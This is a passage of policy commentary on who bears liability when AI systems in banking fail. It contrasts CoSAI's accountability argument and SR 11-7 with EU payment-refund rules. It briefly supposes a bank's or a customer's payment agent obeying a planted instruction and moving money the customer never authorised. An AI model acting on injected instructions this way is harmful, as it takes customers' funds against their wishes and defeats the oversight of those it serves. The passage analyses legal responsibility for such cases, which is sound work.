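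CoSAI argues that when several suppliers are involved, unclear accountability makes it impossible to assign ownership of a model's risk. Its example is SR 11-7, the 2011 American supervisory guidance on models. The argument describes a bank's internal problem well, but in Europe the uncertainty doesn't change who answers to the supervisor.

Similarly, under EU payment law, a bank generally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank's own agent obeys a planted instruction and moves a customer's money, the customer shouldn't have to wait while the bank and its suppliers argue over who is responsible. It is much less clear how the law applies when the hijacked agent belongs to the customer, who gave it permission to make payments, because the bank may see a valid instruction from an authorised account for a payment the customer never wanted.
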